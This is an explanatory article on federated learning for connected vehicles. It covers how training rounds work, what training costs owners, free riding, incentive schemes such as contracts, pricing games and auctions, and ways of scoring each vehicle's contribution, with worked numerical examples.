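# Rewards, reputation and identity privacy for vehicles in federated learning

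## How vehicles train a model together and what it costs them

Federated learning is a method of training one machine-learning model on many participants' data while the data stay where they were recorded. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model's parameters, called the update. The server combines the updates into a new shared model. Google introduced the method to improve word prediction on phone keyboards (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025, *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*), and researchers have since applied it in hospitals, banks and cars.

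Cars record a lot of data that would help train driving software, but training uses their owners' electricity, computing time and mobile data, and reduces their privacy somewhat. Many designs therefore pay the vehicles that take part. Many also keep a reputation score for each vehicle, which summarises its past behaviour and helps decide whether to recruit it and how much to pay. The score has to be tied to a lasting identity, but vehicles keep their occupants' movements private by changing the identities under which they transmit. Much of the research tries to maintain reputation scores while keeping those movements private.

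### One round of training

Suppose a road authority wants a model that looks at a camera image and labels the road ahead as dry, wet, under water, snowy or icy, so that a car can slow down in time. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Safeguarding Federated Learning-based Road Condition Classification*, describe how a fleet would train it. A server announces the task, and vehicles with suitable images and spare computing power volunteer. The server admits a pool of them and draws a random subset for each round, which spreads the work and stops an attacker from arranging to be present every time. Each image needs a correct label, and this has to come from the driver's feedback or from an annotation tool. A round then has four steps:

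1. The server sends the current model, with parameters $w_t$, to the selected vehicles.
2. Vehicle $i$ trains on its own $n_i$ images. In the simplest case it takes one step downhill on its own error, $w_i = w_t - \beta \nabla L_i(w_t)$, where $L_i$ is the model's error on the vehicle's images and $\beta$ sets the size of the step.
3. The vehicle sends back $w_i$, or the update $w_i - w_t$. The two are equivalent, since the server already knows $w_t$.
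4. The server averages what it receives, weighting each vehicle by its number of images:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\, w_i, \qquad n = \sum_i n_i$$

Suppose three vehicles train a model in which one parameter starts at 0.50. Vehicle A has 600 images and returns 0.60, B has 300 and returns 0.40, and C has 100 and returns 0.90. The server weights each value by the vehicle's share of the images, so the new value is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.57. A plain average would give 0.63, because C's 100 images would count as much as A's 600. The server never sees the images and has to rely on the counts the vehicles report, so a vehicle can gain influence over the model by inflating its count.

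A real model has millions of parameters, and the server averages each of them in this way. Vehicles usually take many training steps between uploads, which reduces communication. Combining several local steps with a central average is called federated averaging, or FedAvg, and is the standard method in the field. The rounds repeat until the model stops improving, and the server then sends the final model to the cars.

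### Who takes part and who sees what

| Party | What it does | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Records data, trains, sends updates | Its own data and the shared model |
| Owner or driver | Bears the costs and may receive the payment | Little of the training itself, though much of the data is about them |
| Manufacturer | Builds the car and controls its software | Potentially everything on board |
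| Roadside unit | Relays or combines messages from passing cars | Which transmissions arrive, when and where, and the updates if it combines them |
| Task publisher, or server | Wants the model, recruits vehicles, combines updates, pays | Each update, its data count and the identity attached to it |
| Certification authority | Issues vehicles' credentials | Which credentials belong to which vehicle |

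One organisation can fill several of these roles. A manufacturer may publish tasks for its own fleet, and in *Blockchain-Based Federated Learning in Mobile Edge Networks* (Wang, Li and Liu, 2021), anyone may publish one. In that system, edge servers such as mobile base stations each average the updates of the vehicles within reach, and a cloud server then averages the results. The extra layer reduces traffic on the long links to the cloud, but it also adds operators who handle individual updates.

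Designs differ in how far they trust these operators. Liu and Papadimitratos assume a trusted server and have vehicles connect to it under pseudonyms, short-lived credentials that stand in for the registered identity. Wang and colleagues treat every edge server as honest-but-curious, meaning that it follows the protocol, so it computes the average correctly and pays what it owes, but its operator tries to learn what they can from the messages it receives. The assumption matters because an update can leak information about the data used to compute it.

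### How cars differ from phones

A car has its data available and its computer running while it moves, so it may leave a roadside unit's range or lose its connection altogether before it finishes a round of training. A phone, by contrast, can train overnight while it is charging and on home Wi-Fi.

In *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Cherukuri, Sha and Huang (2025) simulated cars dropping out of training and found that this did little harm unless the cars with the most data dropped out. They divided labelled driving images unevenly among eight simulated cars and scored the resulting detector from 0 to 100 on how well it found and classified objects. Losing any one car left the score between 58.6 and 60.7. Losing the two cars with the least data left it at 59.1, but losing the two with the most, which held about three quarters of the labelled vehicles,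 cut it to 47.8. The server can instead stop waiting for every car and average updates as they arrive. After ten rounds, this brought one detector, YOLOv8, to only 45.7 on the same images, against 61.5 when the server waited for everyone, because the faster cars dominated the average.

Cars on different routes also collect different data. YOLOv8 scored 62.5 by day and 51.3 by night when only cars with daytime images trained it, and 48.6 by day and 54.2 by night when only cars with night images did. A car that takes the same motorway every morning collects many images with little variety, so the number of images is a poor guide to how much a car can improve the model.

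Driving data also record where someone was. *A Survey on Privacy-Preserving Computing in the Automotive Domain* (2025) lists locations and driving patterns among the things that training data for driver-assistance systems can expose. Even a photograph alone may reveal a location. Liu and Papadimitratos point to GeoSpy, a tool that estimates within seconds where someone took a picture. AI Sweden, the Swedish national centre for applied AI, gives two examples of people whose privacy is at risk: drivers who visit sensitive destinations and pedestrians who happen to be in view. Unlike the driver, the pedestrians have no say in whether the car takes part in training.

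### What training costs a vehicle

Federated learning reduces how much data vehicles upload, because they send model updates instead of raw sensor data. According to Cherukuri and colleagues, an autonomous vehicle can produce 20 to 40 terabytes of sensor data a day, and a fast 5G link may deliver only about 4 megabits per second to each vehicle. At that rate, uploading 20 terabytes would take more than a year. Model updates are far smaller, but sending them still uses bandwidth.

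**Energy.** In the same study, training on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre processor, drew between 250 and 375 watts, depending on the detector, image size and batch size. The simulated car with the most data needed 936 seconds to train YOLOv8 for ten rounds at medium resolution. That is a little under 0.1 kilowatt-hours, enough to drive an electric car roughly half a kilometre. A processor in a car would take longer, and the estimate excludes the radio's energy use. Most energy estimates assume a steady mobile connection, an assumption that Orange's *Connected mobility and federated AI* criticises. Orange's team at Belfort ran a proof of concept to measure the client's energy use in the field.

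**Computing.** I expect vehicles to run short of computing capacity before electricity, since training competes with the software that drives the car. At medium resolution, the detectors filled about 25 to 32 gigabytes of the processor's memory. At high resolution, training on four images at a time instead of 32 reduced the requirement to 9 to 12 gigabytes, but YOLOv8 then took 2,488 seconds instead of 1,764 and its score on the harder images fell from 66.7 to 62.9. Small models are much easier to train. In *FedADAS*, Mujtaba, Radchenko and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise a yawning driver, using two NVIDIA Jetson boards, which are small computers that fit in a vehicle. Their smallest model took six minutes per pass through the data on the stronger board and under ten on the weaker, while a large detector took five hours and thirteen hours.

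**Bandwidth.** The detectors that Cherukuri and colleagues tested have between 57 and 155 million parameters. At four bytes each, one upload is 230 to 620 megabytes, which takes between 8 and 21 minutes at 4 megabits per second, and the car also has to download the new model. Mujtaba and colleagues instead have each car send its model's outputs on a shared set of images, and the other cars learn from those outputs. They report up to 9,974 times less traffic. Their text says the shared images come from open benchmarks and controlled test runs, but in their pseudocode every car sends the server samples of its own data, which federated learning is supposed to keep in the car.

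**Exposure.** The data can be more intimate than road images. *QoS-Aware Federated Learning for Multimodal In-Cabin Interaction in Smart Vehicles* (2026) uses drivers' pulse and brain signals alongside video of the cabin. An owner who joins accepts some risk that updates will reveal part of this data, and that risk, unlike electricity, can't be priced.

### Why free riding pays

Everyone who takes part normally receives the same finished model, so owners are tempted to let others do the training. Suppose there are 100 cars, training costs each owner €1, and each car's contribution improves the model by an amount worth 2 cents to every owner. If all of them train, each owner gets a model worth €2 and is €1 better off. An owner who quietly stops still gets a model worth €1.98 and pays nothing, a gain of 98 cents. Every owner has this incentive, but if they all stop there is no model. The same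 problem arises whenever a contribution costs more than it is worth to the contributor but less than it is worth to the whole fleet.

A free rider is a participant that takes the reward or the model without doing the training. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe three ways to do it. The simplest is to send the server's model back unchanged. In the example above, if C returned 0.50, the average would be 0.53 instead of 0.57, and the server would have trouble telling C from an honest car whose images held nothing new. A more careful free rider adds a little random noise first. Another subtracts the previous shared model from the current one and submits the difference as its own update. Training usually still converges with free riders present, but the model is worse and the honest participants have done all the training.

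Wang and colleagues argue that owners of high-quality data may be reluctant to take part when cars with poor data get the same benefit, so a scheme without rewards tends to lose the participants it most needs. This is the basic reason for rewarding vehicles according to what they contribute.

### Two ways to protect an update

Differential privacy limits how much any one participant, or any one record, can change what the system releases. The vehicle or the server clips each update, scaling it down if it exceeds a fixed size, and then adds random noise. The limit is measured by a number called epsilon. In the basic definition, including one participant's data can make any given output at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times more or less likely, which is a factor of about 1.1 at an epsilon of 0.1, 2.7 at 1 and 22,000 at 10. A smaller epsilon is stricter and requires more noise. If the server adds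 the noise, it has already seen the raw updates. In the local version, which Wang and colleagues use, each vehicle adds noise before sending its update. This protects the vehicle from a server that tries to infer its data, but it reduces accuracy more.

Secure aggregation lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. Each pair of vehicles agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. In the example above, the weighted updates of A, B and C are 0.06, −0.03 and 0.04. If A and B share the number 5, A and C share 2, and B and C share 7, the server receives 7.06, 1.97 and −8.96. Each message alone reveals nothing about the vehicle's update, but together they add up to 0.07, the correct change. If C drives into a tunnel before sending, the random numbers it shares with A and B no longer cancel, so practical protocols need a way to recover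 from dropouts.

### What runs on real cars

Several projects in Sweden are trying to move this work into vehicles. The state research institute RISE and Zenseact, a company that develops driving software, have published a joint paper on detecting obstacles and other road users. According to RISE's *Cars that learn from each other to detect road hazards*, the paper examines how cars can train together without sending images to a data centre, and how one generation of cars can pass on what it has learned to the next. Zenseact has also released a large open dataset. According to Flower's *Federated Fleet Learning*, a fleet with full sensor equipment recorded it over two years in 14 European countries. The data come from real roads, but training on a stored dataset is still very different from training in a moving car.

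RISE's *DREAM* is a 24-month project with Zenseact, AI Sweden and the software company Scaleout. It has a budget of 15.8 million Swedish kronor and plans to collect a new dataset with a sensor-equipped fleet. It relies mainly on unlabelled data, which would avoid the work of labelling. The plan also includes a testbed and real-world validation, according to *DREAM*, the project page of Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that funds it. AI Sweden's *Federated Fleet Learning* describes an earlier project with Volvo Cars and Zenseact, which began in 2023 and used the two companies' development fleet. It aimed to make on-board training ready for use and to work out what computing hardware the next generation of cars would need. The sources describe the aims of both projects, not their results.

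NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* describes the clearest case of production use, though no cars take part in the training. The platform had run for over a year and produced a dozen driving models, most of them at least as good as locally trained ones. Its two participants are training systems that hold driving data from different countries, to comply with laws that restrict moving the data abroad. The server takes an update from one participant at a time and passes the model on to the next. Even between data centres, network outages of five to ten minutes terminated training jobs until the engineers added a way to resume them.

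Studies with many separate cars simulate them, to varying degrees. *FLAD* (2025) used synthetic scenes from the CARLA driving simulator and 50 virtual vehicles, with five active in each round. The in-cabin study used recordings of real drivers but simulated its ten cars, their network conditions and their energy budgets. Cherukuri and colleagues used real road images but simulated their cars one after another on a single processor, without modelling bandwidth. Mujtaba and colleagues used the most realistic hardware, taking training times from real boards that were not installed in cars, and included up to 115 participants.

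With both NVIDIA's platform and the Swedish development fleet, the companies that want the model also control the machines that train it, so they don't have to persuade anyone to take part. AI Sweden describes the cars that customers have already bought as an untapped source of data for Zenseact. To use those cars, a company would need their owners to agree, and the owners would bear the costs.

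## Paying vehicles to take part: contracts, pricing games and auctions

In practice, only a car's owner knows how fast its processor is, how much of the processor's time is free and how good the car's images are, so a task publisher can't pay each owner just enough to cover the cost of training. A flat rate wastes money. If one car can train for €1 and another for €3, a publisher that wants both has to offer €3 to each. Asking owners about their costs doesn't help, because the owner who needs €1 has an incentive to ask for €3.

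Researchers have borrowed three payment schemes from economics: a menu of contracts, an announced price and an auction. *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning* (Tu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) lists the properties such a scheme should have, and two matter most here. A scheme is individually rational if nobody loses by taking part, and incentive-compatible, or truthful, if nobody gains by giving false information.

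### A menu of contracts

*Incentive Design for Efficient Federated Learning in Mobile Networks* (Kang, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) sorts participants into types by the quality of their data. Participants with better data need fewer passes of training, so they use less energy on the same job. The task publisher can't tell which type each participant is, but it knows from earlier tasks how common each type is. It publishes a menu in which each item pairs a processor speed with a reward, and each participant picks an item or declines.

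For a fixed amount of work, a processor's energy use grows with the square of its speed. Leaving out constants and the cost of sending the update, a job of effort $e$ therefore costs an owner of type $\theta$ an amount $e^2/\theta$. If the publisher designs the item with effort $e_n$ and reward $R_n$ for type $n$, the menu has to meet two conditions:

$$R_n - \frac{e_n^2}{\theta_n} \ge 0, \qquad R_n - \frac{e_n^2}{\theta_n} \ge R_m - \frac{e_m^2}{\theta_n} \ \text{ for every other item } m$$

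The first is individual rationality. The second is incentive compatibility, which means that each type gains at least as much from its own item as from any other.

Suppose an ordinary vehicle is type 1 and a good vehicle is type 2. The publisher offers a small job, with effort 1 and a reward of €1, and a large job, with effort 2 and a reward of €2.50. Each owner's gain is the reward minus the cost:

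| | Small job | Large job |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vehicle | 1 − 1 = €0 | 2.50 − 4 = −€1.50 |
| Good vehicle | 1 − 0.50 = €0.50 | 2.50 − 2 = €0.50 |

The owner of the ordinary vehicle takes the small job and breaks even. The owner of the good vehicle gains 50 cents with either job. Theorists assume that an indifferent owner takes the intended job, and a real publisher could add a cent to make sure.

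The large job costs the good vehicle's owner only €2, so a publisher that could recognise the vehicle would pay €2. It can't, so it has to pay €2.50, because at any lower reward the owner would do better with the small job. Economists call the extra 50 cents an information rent.

With ten types, the menu has to satisfy ten participation conditions and 90 comparisons between items. Kang and colleagues use three results to cut this to ten conditions:

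- A higher type must do more work and receive more money.
- Only the lowest type's participation condition matters. A good vehicle can do the small job more cheaply than an ordinary one, so if the ordinary vehicle breaks even, the good vehicle gains.
- Each type needs a comparison only with the item one step below its own. An ordinary vehicle's owner would want €4 for the large job, so nobody needs to worry about owners picking upwards.

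A third type shows why one step down is enough. Suppose a type 3 vehicle should do effort 3, which costs its owner €3. The same owner could take the large job for a gain of €1.17 or the small job for a gain of 67 cents. The large job is the more tempting, so the publisher has to pay €3 plus €1.17, or €4.17. It sets every reward at the lowest level that still meets the condition, which gives a general formula:

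$$R_n = \frac{e_1^2}{\theta_1} + \sum_{k=2}^{n} \frac{e_k^2 - e_{k-1}^2}{\theta_k}$$

For three types this is 1 + 3/2 + 5/3, again €4.17.

The publisher can lower the rent by making the small job smaller. If it halves the effort required, it can pay 25 cents for the small job and only about €2.13 for the large one. This saves 37 cents on each good vehicle but gets half as much work from each ordinary one. The optimal menu balances the saving against the lost work, and it assigns less work to the lower types when the higher types are more common.

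An owner who picks an item reveals the vehicle's type to the publisher, which then knows how good the data behind that vehicle's credential are, even if it never learns whose car it is. In Kang and colleagues' scheme, the publisher also withholds payment from participants that misbehave or fail to finish, and blacklists them. The blacklist works only if the publisher can recognise them next time. Some designs offer the menu only to vehicles with a good reputation score.

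Kang and colleagues tested their menu by simulating 100 mobile devices, none of them vehicles, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They checked four of the ten equally common types, and each gained most from the item designed for it. The conditions guarantee that result, so the test confirms the arithmetic but gives little evidence of how real owners would choose.

### Announcing a price

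A publisher can instead announce one price and let owners decide how much work to do. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and the followers respond. The leader finds its best move by working backwards from the responses it expects.

The publisher could instead pay the same ordinary and good vehicles a single price of $p$ euros per unit of effort. An owner then gains $pe - e^2/\theta$, which is largest at $e = p\theta/2$, so the two vehicles together supply $1.5p$ units. If each unit is worth €4 to the publisher, its profit is $1.5p(4-p)$, which is largest at a price of €2. The ordinary vehicle does one unit and the good vehicle two, as under the menu, but the publisher pays €6 instead of €3.50, and the owners keep €3 after costs instead of €0.50. The menu also earned the publisher more than a Stackelberg price did in the simulation by Kang and colleagues.

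The price of €2 and the two efforts form a Stackelberg equilibrium. Neither owner gains by changing their effort at that price, and the publisher can't raise its profit by changing the price, given how the owners will respond. In this example the publisher doesn't need to know the owners' types, because €2 is the best price whatever they are. With more complicated costs, it has to predict the owners' responses.

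AlSagabi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Framework for Private Data Sharing in Vehicular Networks*, apply the method to cars that sell their location data, without any federated learning. The buyer moves first and sets three things: the payment $c_1$ for each transmission, the frequency $f_d$ at which cars transmit, and the number $s$ of servers that receive the data. An owner then compares the pay with a privacy loss $L$ and takes part if the difference is worth it:

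$$c_1 f_d - L(f_d, s)$$

Transmitting twice as often doubles the pay but makes the car easier to track. Adding servers reduces the privacy loss, because the car sends each message to one server at random and each operator sees fewer points along the car's route. AlSagabi and colleagues estimated this loss by measuring how accurately an adversary could rebuild a route from part of the location data of real vehicles. The buyer still receives every time-stamped location, so extra servers protect drivers from the server operators but not from the buyer.

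In another pricing game, *FedParking* (2021), parking-lot operators announce rewards, and drivers choose a lot and how much idle computing power to share while parked. The rewards can offset the parking fee. In *FEDBUD* (2026), a server announces payments and each participant decides how much data to use and how large an epsilon to accept, so the server is in effect paying for less noise. In *A Blockchain based Federated Learning for Message Dissemination in Vehicular Networks* (2021), vehicles train a model used to choose which cars relay road messages, and the relays pay the vehicles that trained it in proportion to the data each used.

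### Learning the price

A publisher that can't predict how owners will respond can try prices and watch. Zhao, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *LeFi*, designed a method for this with connected and automated vehicles in mind. A vehicle that trains on an amount of data $D$ receives

$$\alpha\,(1 - e^{-\beta D})$$

so its pay rises with the data, ever more slowly, towards a cap $\alpha$. The server sets a separate cap for each vehicle. It doesn't know how much data a vehicle will use at a given cap, so it estimates this from past rounds with Gaussian process regression, a method that fits a curve to observations and also estimates how uncertain the curve is. In each round the server estimates how much more data a slightly higher cap would bring from each vehicle. It then adjusts the caps in the direction that should improve the model, and scales them all down if the total exceeds its budget.

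Zhao and colleagues tested LeFi in a simulation with ten vehicles, a budget of $5 and a limit of one minute per round. They measured training costs and accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, with a desktop NVIDIA graphics processor. They compared LeFi with random search and with BARA, which fits a single model to all the vehicles' rewards at once. LeFi settled after about 20 rounds and reached the highest accuracy, and its lead grew with the number of vehicles. With a budget of $25, the three methods did about equally well because every vehicle contributed all its data.

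The lead was small, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The simulated accuracy comes from a fitted formula with a typical error of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so I would not read much into small differences. Each simulated vehicle maximises its gain in the current round only, so the simulation leaves out owners who hold back in the hope of a better offer.

### Auctions

In a reverse auction, the owners name their prices and the publisher buys from the lowest bidders. According to Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, this is the most common type of auction in federated learning. If the publisher paid each winner its own bid, everyone would bid above cost, so truthful auctions set a winner's payment independently of its bid.

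Suppose the publisher needs two cars and three owners bid their true costs of €2, €3 and €5. The publisher hires the two lowest bidders and pays each of them €5, the lowest losing bid. No owner can gain by bidding anything other than the true cost. If the owner with a cost of €2 bids €4 instead, that owner still wins and is still paid €5, but a bid of €6 would lose the job and the €3 gain. If the owner with a cost of €5 bids €2.50, that owner wins, but the lowest losing bid is now €3, so the owner loses €2.

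*An Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning in Wireless Cellular network* (2020) gives the general condition for truthful bidding in two parts. The selection must be monotone, so a winner who lowers its bid still wins. Each winner's payment must depend on its critical value, the bid above which it would have lost, and not on its own bid. The best-known truthful design is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which pays each winner the amount by which the others' costs would rise without it. In the example, the publisher would hire the €3 and €5 cars if the €2 car were absent. The others' costs would rise from €3 to €8, so the €2 car earns €5.

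Finding the best set of winners becomes very slow when bids differ in quality as well as price. *Toward an Automated Auction Framework for Wireless Federated Learning Services Market* (2019) therefore groups participants by how much their mix of data differs from the overall mix, then selects winners greedily.

*Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an auction for smart vehicles. Each vehicle's bid includes the energy that one pass of training would take and the state of its radio link. At its first task, the vehicle also reports how many examples it has of each category. The server keeps a running count of the training data each category has received and favors vehicles that would fill the gaps. It selects vehicles before training starts, so those not selected don't train needlessly. Payments follow the VCG rule, and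 each vehicle puts down a deposit, which discourages it from dropping out before delivering its results.

Tan and colleagues prove that the auction is individually rational and truthful. They also argue that a vehicle would find it hard to profit from lying about its data, because it doesn't know what data the others hold or which vehicles the server picked before, so it can't predict which categories are scarce. That argument is weaker for driving data, where any owner can guess that the fleet has too few images of icy roads. In simulations on several datasets, some from vehicle settings, the auction improved accuracy over other methods by 2% to 61%. It reached the target accuracy with 20% to 75% of the rounds and 32% to 87% of the energy that the other methods needed.

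The publisher pays extra to get truthful bids. In the example, it pays €10 for work that costs the owners €5, and the rule does not keep payments within a budget. The rule also depends on competition. If the car with a cost of €5 drives out of range before the auction, no losing bid remains and the publisher has to set a maximum payment itself. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya criticise many existing schemes for assuming that the participants never change, or that nobody leaves before a round ends. They describe a vehicle auction by Wu and colleagues that uses reinforcement learning to adapt as vehicles periodically come and go.

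### Paying for work the publisher can't check

All these schemes depend on accurate information about what each vehicle did. Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, argue that when pay depends on what participants report about their data, accuracy or costs, the best strategy is to report excellent results and skip the training. They list many schemes with this weakness, including a second 2019 contract design from Kang's group, which adds reputation scores.

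The objection also applies to the menu in the worked example. The owner of the ordinary vehicle could take the large job, send back the server's model with a little noise added and collect €2.50. Incentive compatibility only ensures that an owner who does the work picks the right item. Blacklisting helps only if the publisher notices the fake update. The same problem affects the relays that pay by the amount of data used, and LeFi, where the server learns its prices from the data sizes that vehicles report.

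*Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution* (Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) discourages free riding more directly, by changing what participants receive. A device that uses no more data than it would have used alone gets a model only as accurate as it could have trained alone. The server can ensure this by adding noise to the finished model. A device that uses more data gets a better model and a share of the server's gains, which the server calculates after training. In simulations with 16 devices on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this mechanism greatly increased the amount of data that devices contributed. But the devices still tell the server how much data they used and what each example costs them. It would also be hard to defend deliberately giving some cars a worse copy of a model that warns drivers of ice.

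Witt and colleagues mention one technical fix, a secure area of the processor that can prove which program ran, but doubt that it is practical on phones and small devices. It may be more practical in cars, where the manufacturer controls the computer. The proof still would not show that the training images were real or correctly labelled.

**Renegotiating the contract.** *A Renegotiable contract-theoretic incentive mechanism for Federated learning* (Tan, Tang and Yu, 2025) lets the publisher revise the menu of contracts after watching how participants behave. The publisher starts by assuming that all types are equally common. After 25 of the 50 rounds, it updates the probability of each type with Bayes' theorem. For example, if half the cars are good, and good cars meet the deadline 90% of the time and ordinary ones 30%, a car that met the deadline has a 75% chance of being good. The publisher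 then offers a new contract, and a participant that refuses it keeps the old one.

The simulations had 45 participants and used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits. The main reported gain, 45.76% in the publisher's utility, is an average over four competing methods on one dataset, CIFAR-10 with the data unevenly divided. Compared with an ordinary fixed contract, the gain ranged from under 1% to 28%. These figures measure how well the publisher did, not how much lying the revision prevents. An owner who expects a revision may also change how the car behaves in the first half.

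Witt and colleagues pay participants for agreeing with each other, so the scheme needs no correct answers to check against. Suppose two cars label the same images as wet or dry road, and half the images show wet road. For each image, each car earns 1 if their two labels match and loses 1 if their labels for two different, randomly chosen images match. Two accurate cars always agree on the same image and agree on different images half the time, so each earns 0.5 on average. A car that always answers "wet" earns 0 on average, because its labels match the other car's equally often in both cases.

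An older version of the rule, called correlated agreement, also paid for any pair of labels that occurred together more often than chance. A car that swapped every label, calling wet roads dry, still earned 0.5 because its answers were perfectly predictable, even though they would damage the model. Under the new rule it earns −0.5. The server also no longer needs everyone's reports to work out which pairs are common. Where no shared images exist, the server can compare updates by checking whether two participants moved each parameter in the same direction.

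The rule works only if most participants are honest. If honest cars mislabel 10% of images, an honest car earns 0.32 per image when all the cars are honest, 0.16 when a quarter of them swap their labels, and nothing when half do. When more than half swap, the rule rewards swapped labels over honest ones. An owner who could enter under many identities might control that many cars alone.

Witt and colleagues tested the rule on MNIST, on 672 images of circuit boards divided among five participants, and on fine-tuning language models in four subject areas. In the language-model tests, free riders earned almost nothing and participants who reversed their updates lost money. None of the tests involved vehicles. Uneven data changed the size of the payments, though honest behavior still earned the most. An honest car with the only images of an icy road may therefore agree less with the others and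 earn less, even though its images may be the most useful for training the model.

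## Measuring what each vehicle contributed

To pay for results, a publisher has to estimate how much each vehicle's update improved the model in a given task. Researchers call this estimate a contribution score. Shi, Yu and Leung (2021), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning*, distinguish methods that rely on what participants report about their data from methods that observe how much the model improves. An owner can invent a report, so a careful publisher looks for evidence it can collect itself.

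### Testing the model with and without an update

The most direct method is leave-one-out. The publisher keeps a test set, a collection of labelled images that no vehicle trained on. It averages all the updates and measures the accuracy of the resulting model, then averages again without vehicle $i$'s update and measures the accuracy of that model. The vehicle's score is the difference:

$$\text{LOO}_i = u(N) - u(N \setminus \{i\})$$

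Here $N$ is the group of participating vehicles, and $u(S)$ is the accuracy of a model built from the updates of a group $S$. A fleet of 100 cars needs only 101 tests.

Reject on Negative Influence (RONI) uses this comparison to filter updates, with the publisher dropping any that make the model worse by more than a set margin. *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (Zhang and Yu, 2022) describes a scheme that applies such a threshold to the model's error. The margin has to allow for chance, because an honest car with unusual images may lower the model's score by half a point in one round and improve it later. An attacker can stay within this margin and do a little damage every round.

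Both methods depend on the quality of the test set. If it contains no icy roads, a car that improves the model's performance on ice gets no credit for it. Tests also miss faults that appear only in special circumstances. In a backdoor attack, for example, a participant trains the model to behave normally until it sees a trigger, such as a particular mark on a road sign. In *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, Bouchiha and Blanc (2026) simulated 20 participants learning to recognise traffic signs, six of them attackers. AutoDFL, a method that scores updates by the change in accuracy and error, caught only 18% of the attackers in the worst case and rejected 31% of the honest participants.

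### The Shapley value

Leave-one-out also goes wrong when vehicles have similar data. Suppose vehicles A, B and C would add 40, 40 and 10 points of accuracy on their own, any two together would add 50, and all three would add 60. A and B have mostly the same kind of images, so whichever joins second adds only 10 points, while C adds 10 whoever else takes part. Removing any one vehicle leaves 50 points, so leave-one-out gives each vehicle 10. C gets the same score as A, and the three scores add up to only 30 of the 60 points.

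The trouble is that leave-one-out treats every vehicle as if it had joined last. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, averages a vehicle's gain over every order in which the vehicles could join:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 40 | 10 |
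| B, C, A | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| **Average** | **25** | **25** | **10** |

For $n$ vehicles, the general formula is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\bigr)$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the vehicles in $S$ come before $i$. A joins first in a third of the orders, last in a third, after B alone in a sixth, and after C alone in a sixth. Its value is therefore 40/3 + 10/3 + 10/6 + 40/6 = 25.

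The Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these properties. The values add up to the total gain, vehicles that contribute equally get equal values, and a vehicle that adds nothing to any group gets zero. If the publisher measures two things, such as accuracy by day and by night, a vehicle's value for the pair is the sum of its separate values. *SI-ChainFL* (2026), a design for sharing high-speed rail data, recommends this last property for scoring several qualities of a model at once. These properties don't stop an owner from gaming the rule. For example, A's owner could raise the car's 25 points to 30 by registering it twice.

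### Too many groups to test

Three vehicles form seven possible groups, 20 form about a million, and 100 form about $10^{30}$. To measure contributions exactly, the publisher would have to repeat the whole training for each group. *TRIP-Shapley* (2025) describes the usual shortcut of storing the updates from one training run and averaging different subsets of them afterwards. This avoids retraining, but the publisher still has to test every group.

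In *Rewarding the Heroes*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) computed exact values for 16 participants, which took about five hours (18,500 seconds) on data-centre processors. At the same speed, 20 participants would take three and a half days and 30 would take almost ten years.

Sampling methods draw some orders at random, add the vehicles one at a time in each order and average each vehicle's gains in accuracy. Many also stop partway through an order once further vehicles hardly change the accuracy. The result depends on how many orders the server draws. In the example, a server that drew only the first two rows of the table would credit A with 40 points and B with 10. Cheng and colleagues drew 10,000 orders for 100 participants holding chest X-rays, which took 19,200 seconds.

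Their own method took 14 seconds on the same task. It compresses the updates and sorts participants with similar updates into about ten groups. It then samples 50 orderings of the groups rather than of individual participants, and divides each group's value among its members, giving the most to those whose updates point most strongly in the direction that reduces the error on the test set. On the task with 16 participants, its ranking had a correlation of 0.985 with the exact one, where 1 is a perfect match.

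Even an accurate Shapley value describes only one training run. Pejo, Biczok and Frank (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, found that changing how the server combines updates can substantially change the scores, and that attackers can raise their own scores or lower other people's. Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State (2026), in *FedRandom*, reduce the instability by collecting more samples of each score. This made scores more stable in over 90% of their tests, and in half of the tests it brought them more than a third closer to the true values. If a publisher pays in exact proportion to a single estimate, noise in that estimate affects how much each owner receives.

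Contributions to qualities other than accuracy are also worth rewarding. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, measured how much participants contributed to a model's tolerance of noisy data, its resistance to inputs designed to fool it, and its fairness between demographic groups. No participant contributed most to all three, and the qualities were largely independent. A car that improves accuracy on clear days may do little to help the model cope with a dirty lens.

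### Checking that the training took place

Accuracy tests can't distinguish a free rider from an honest car whose images held nothing new. A signed record from the secure area of the car's processor can help, and the simplest one is of how long training took. If a car reports training on 600 images at ten images a second, one pass should have taken about a minute, so a signed time of five seconds shows that the report is false. But the owner could pass this check by training for a minute on copies of one photograph.

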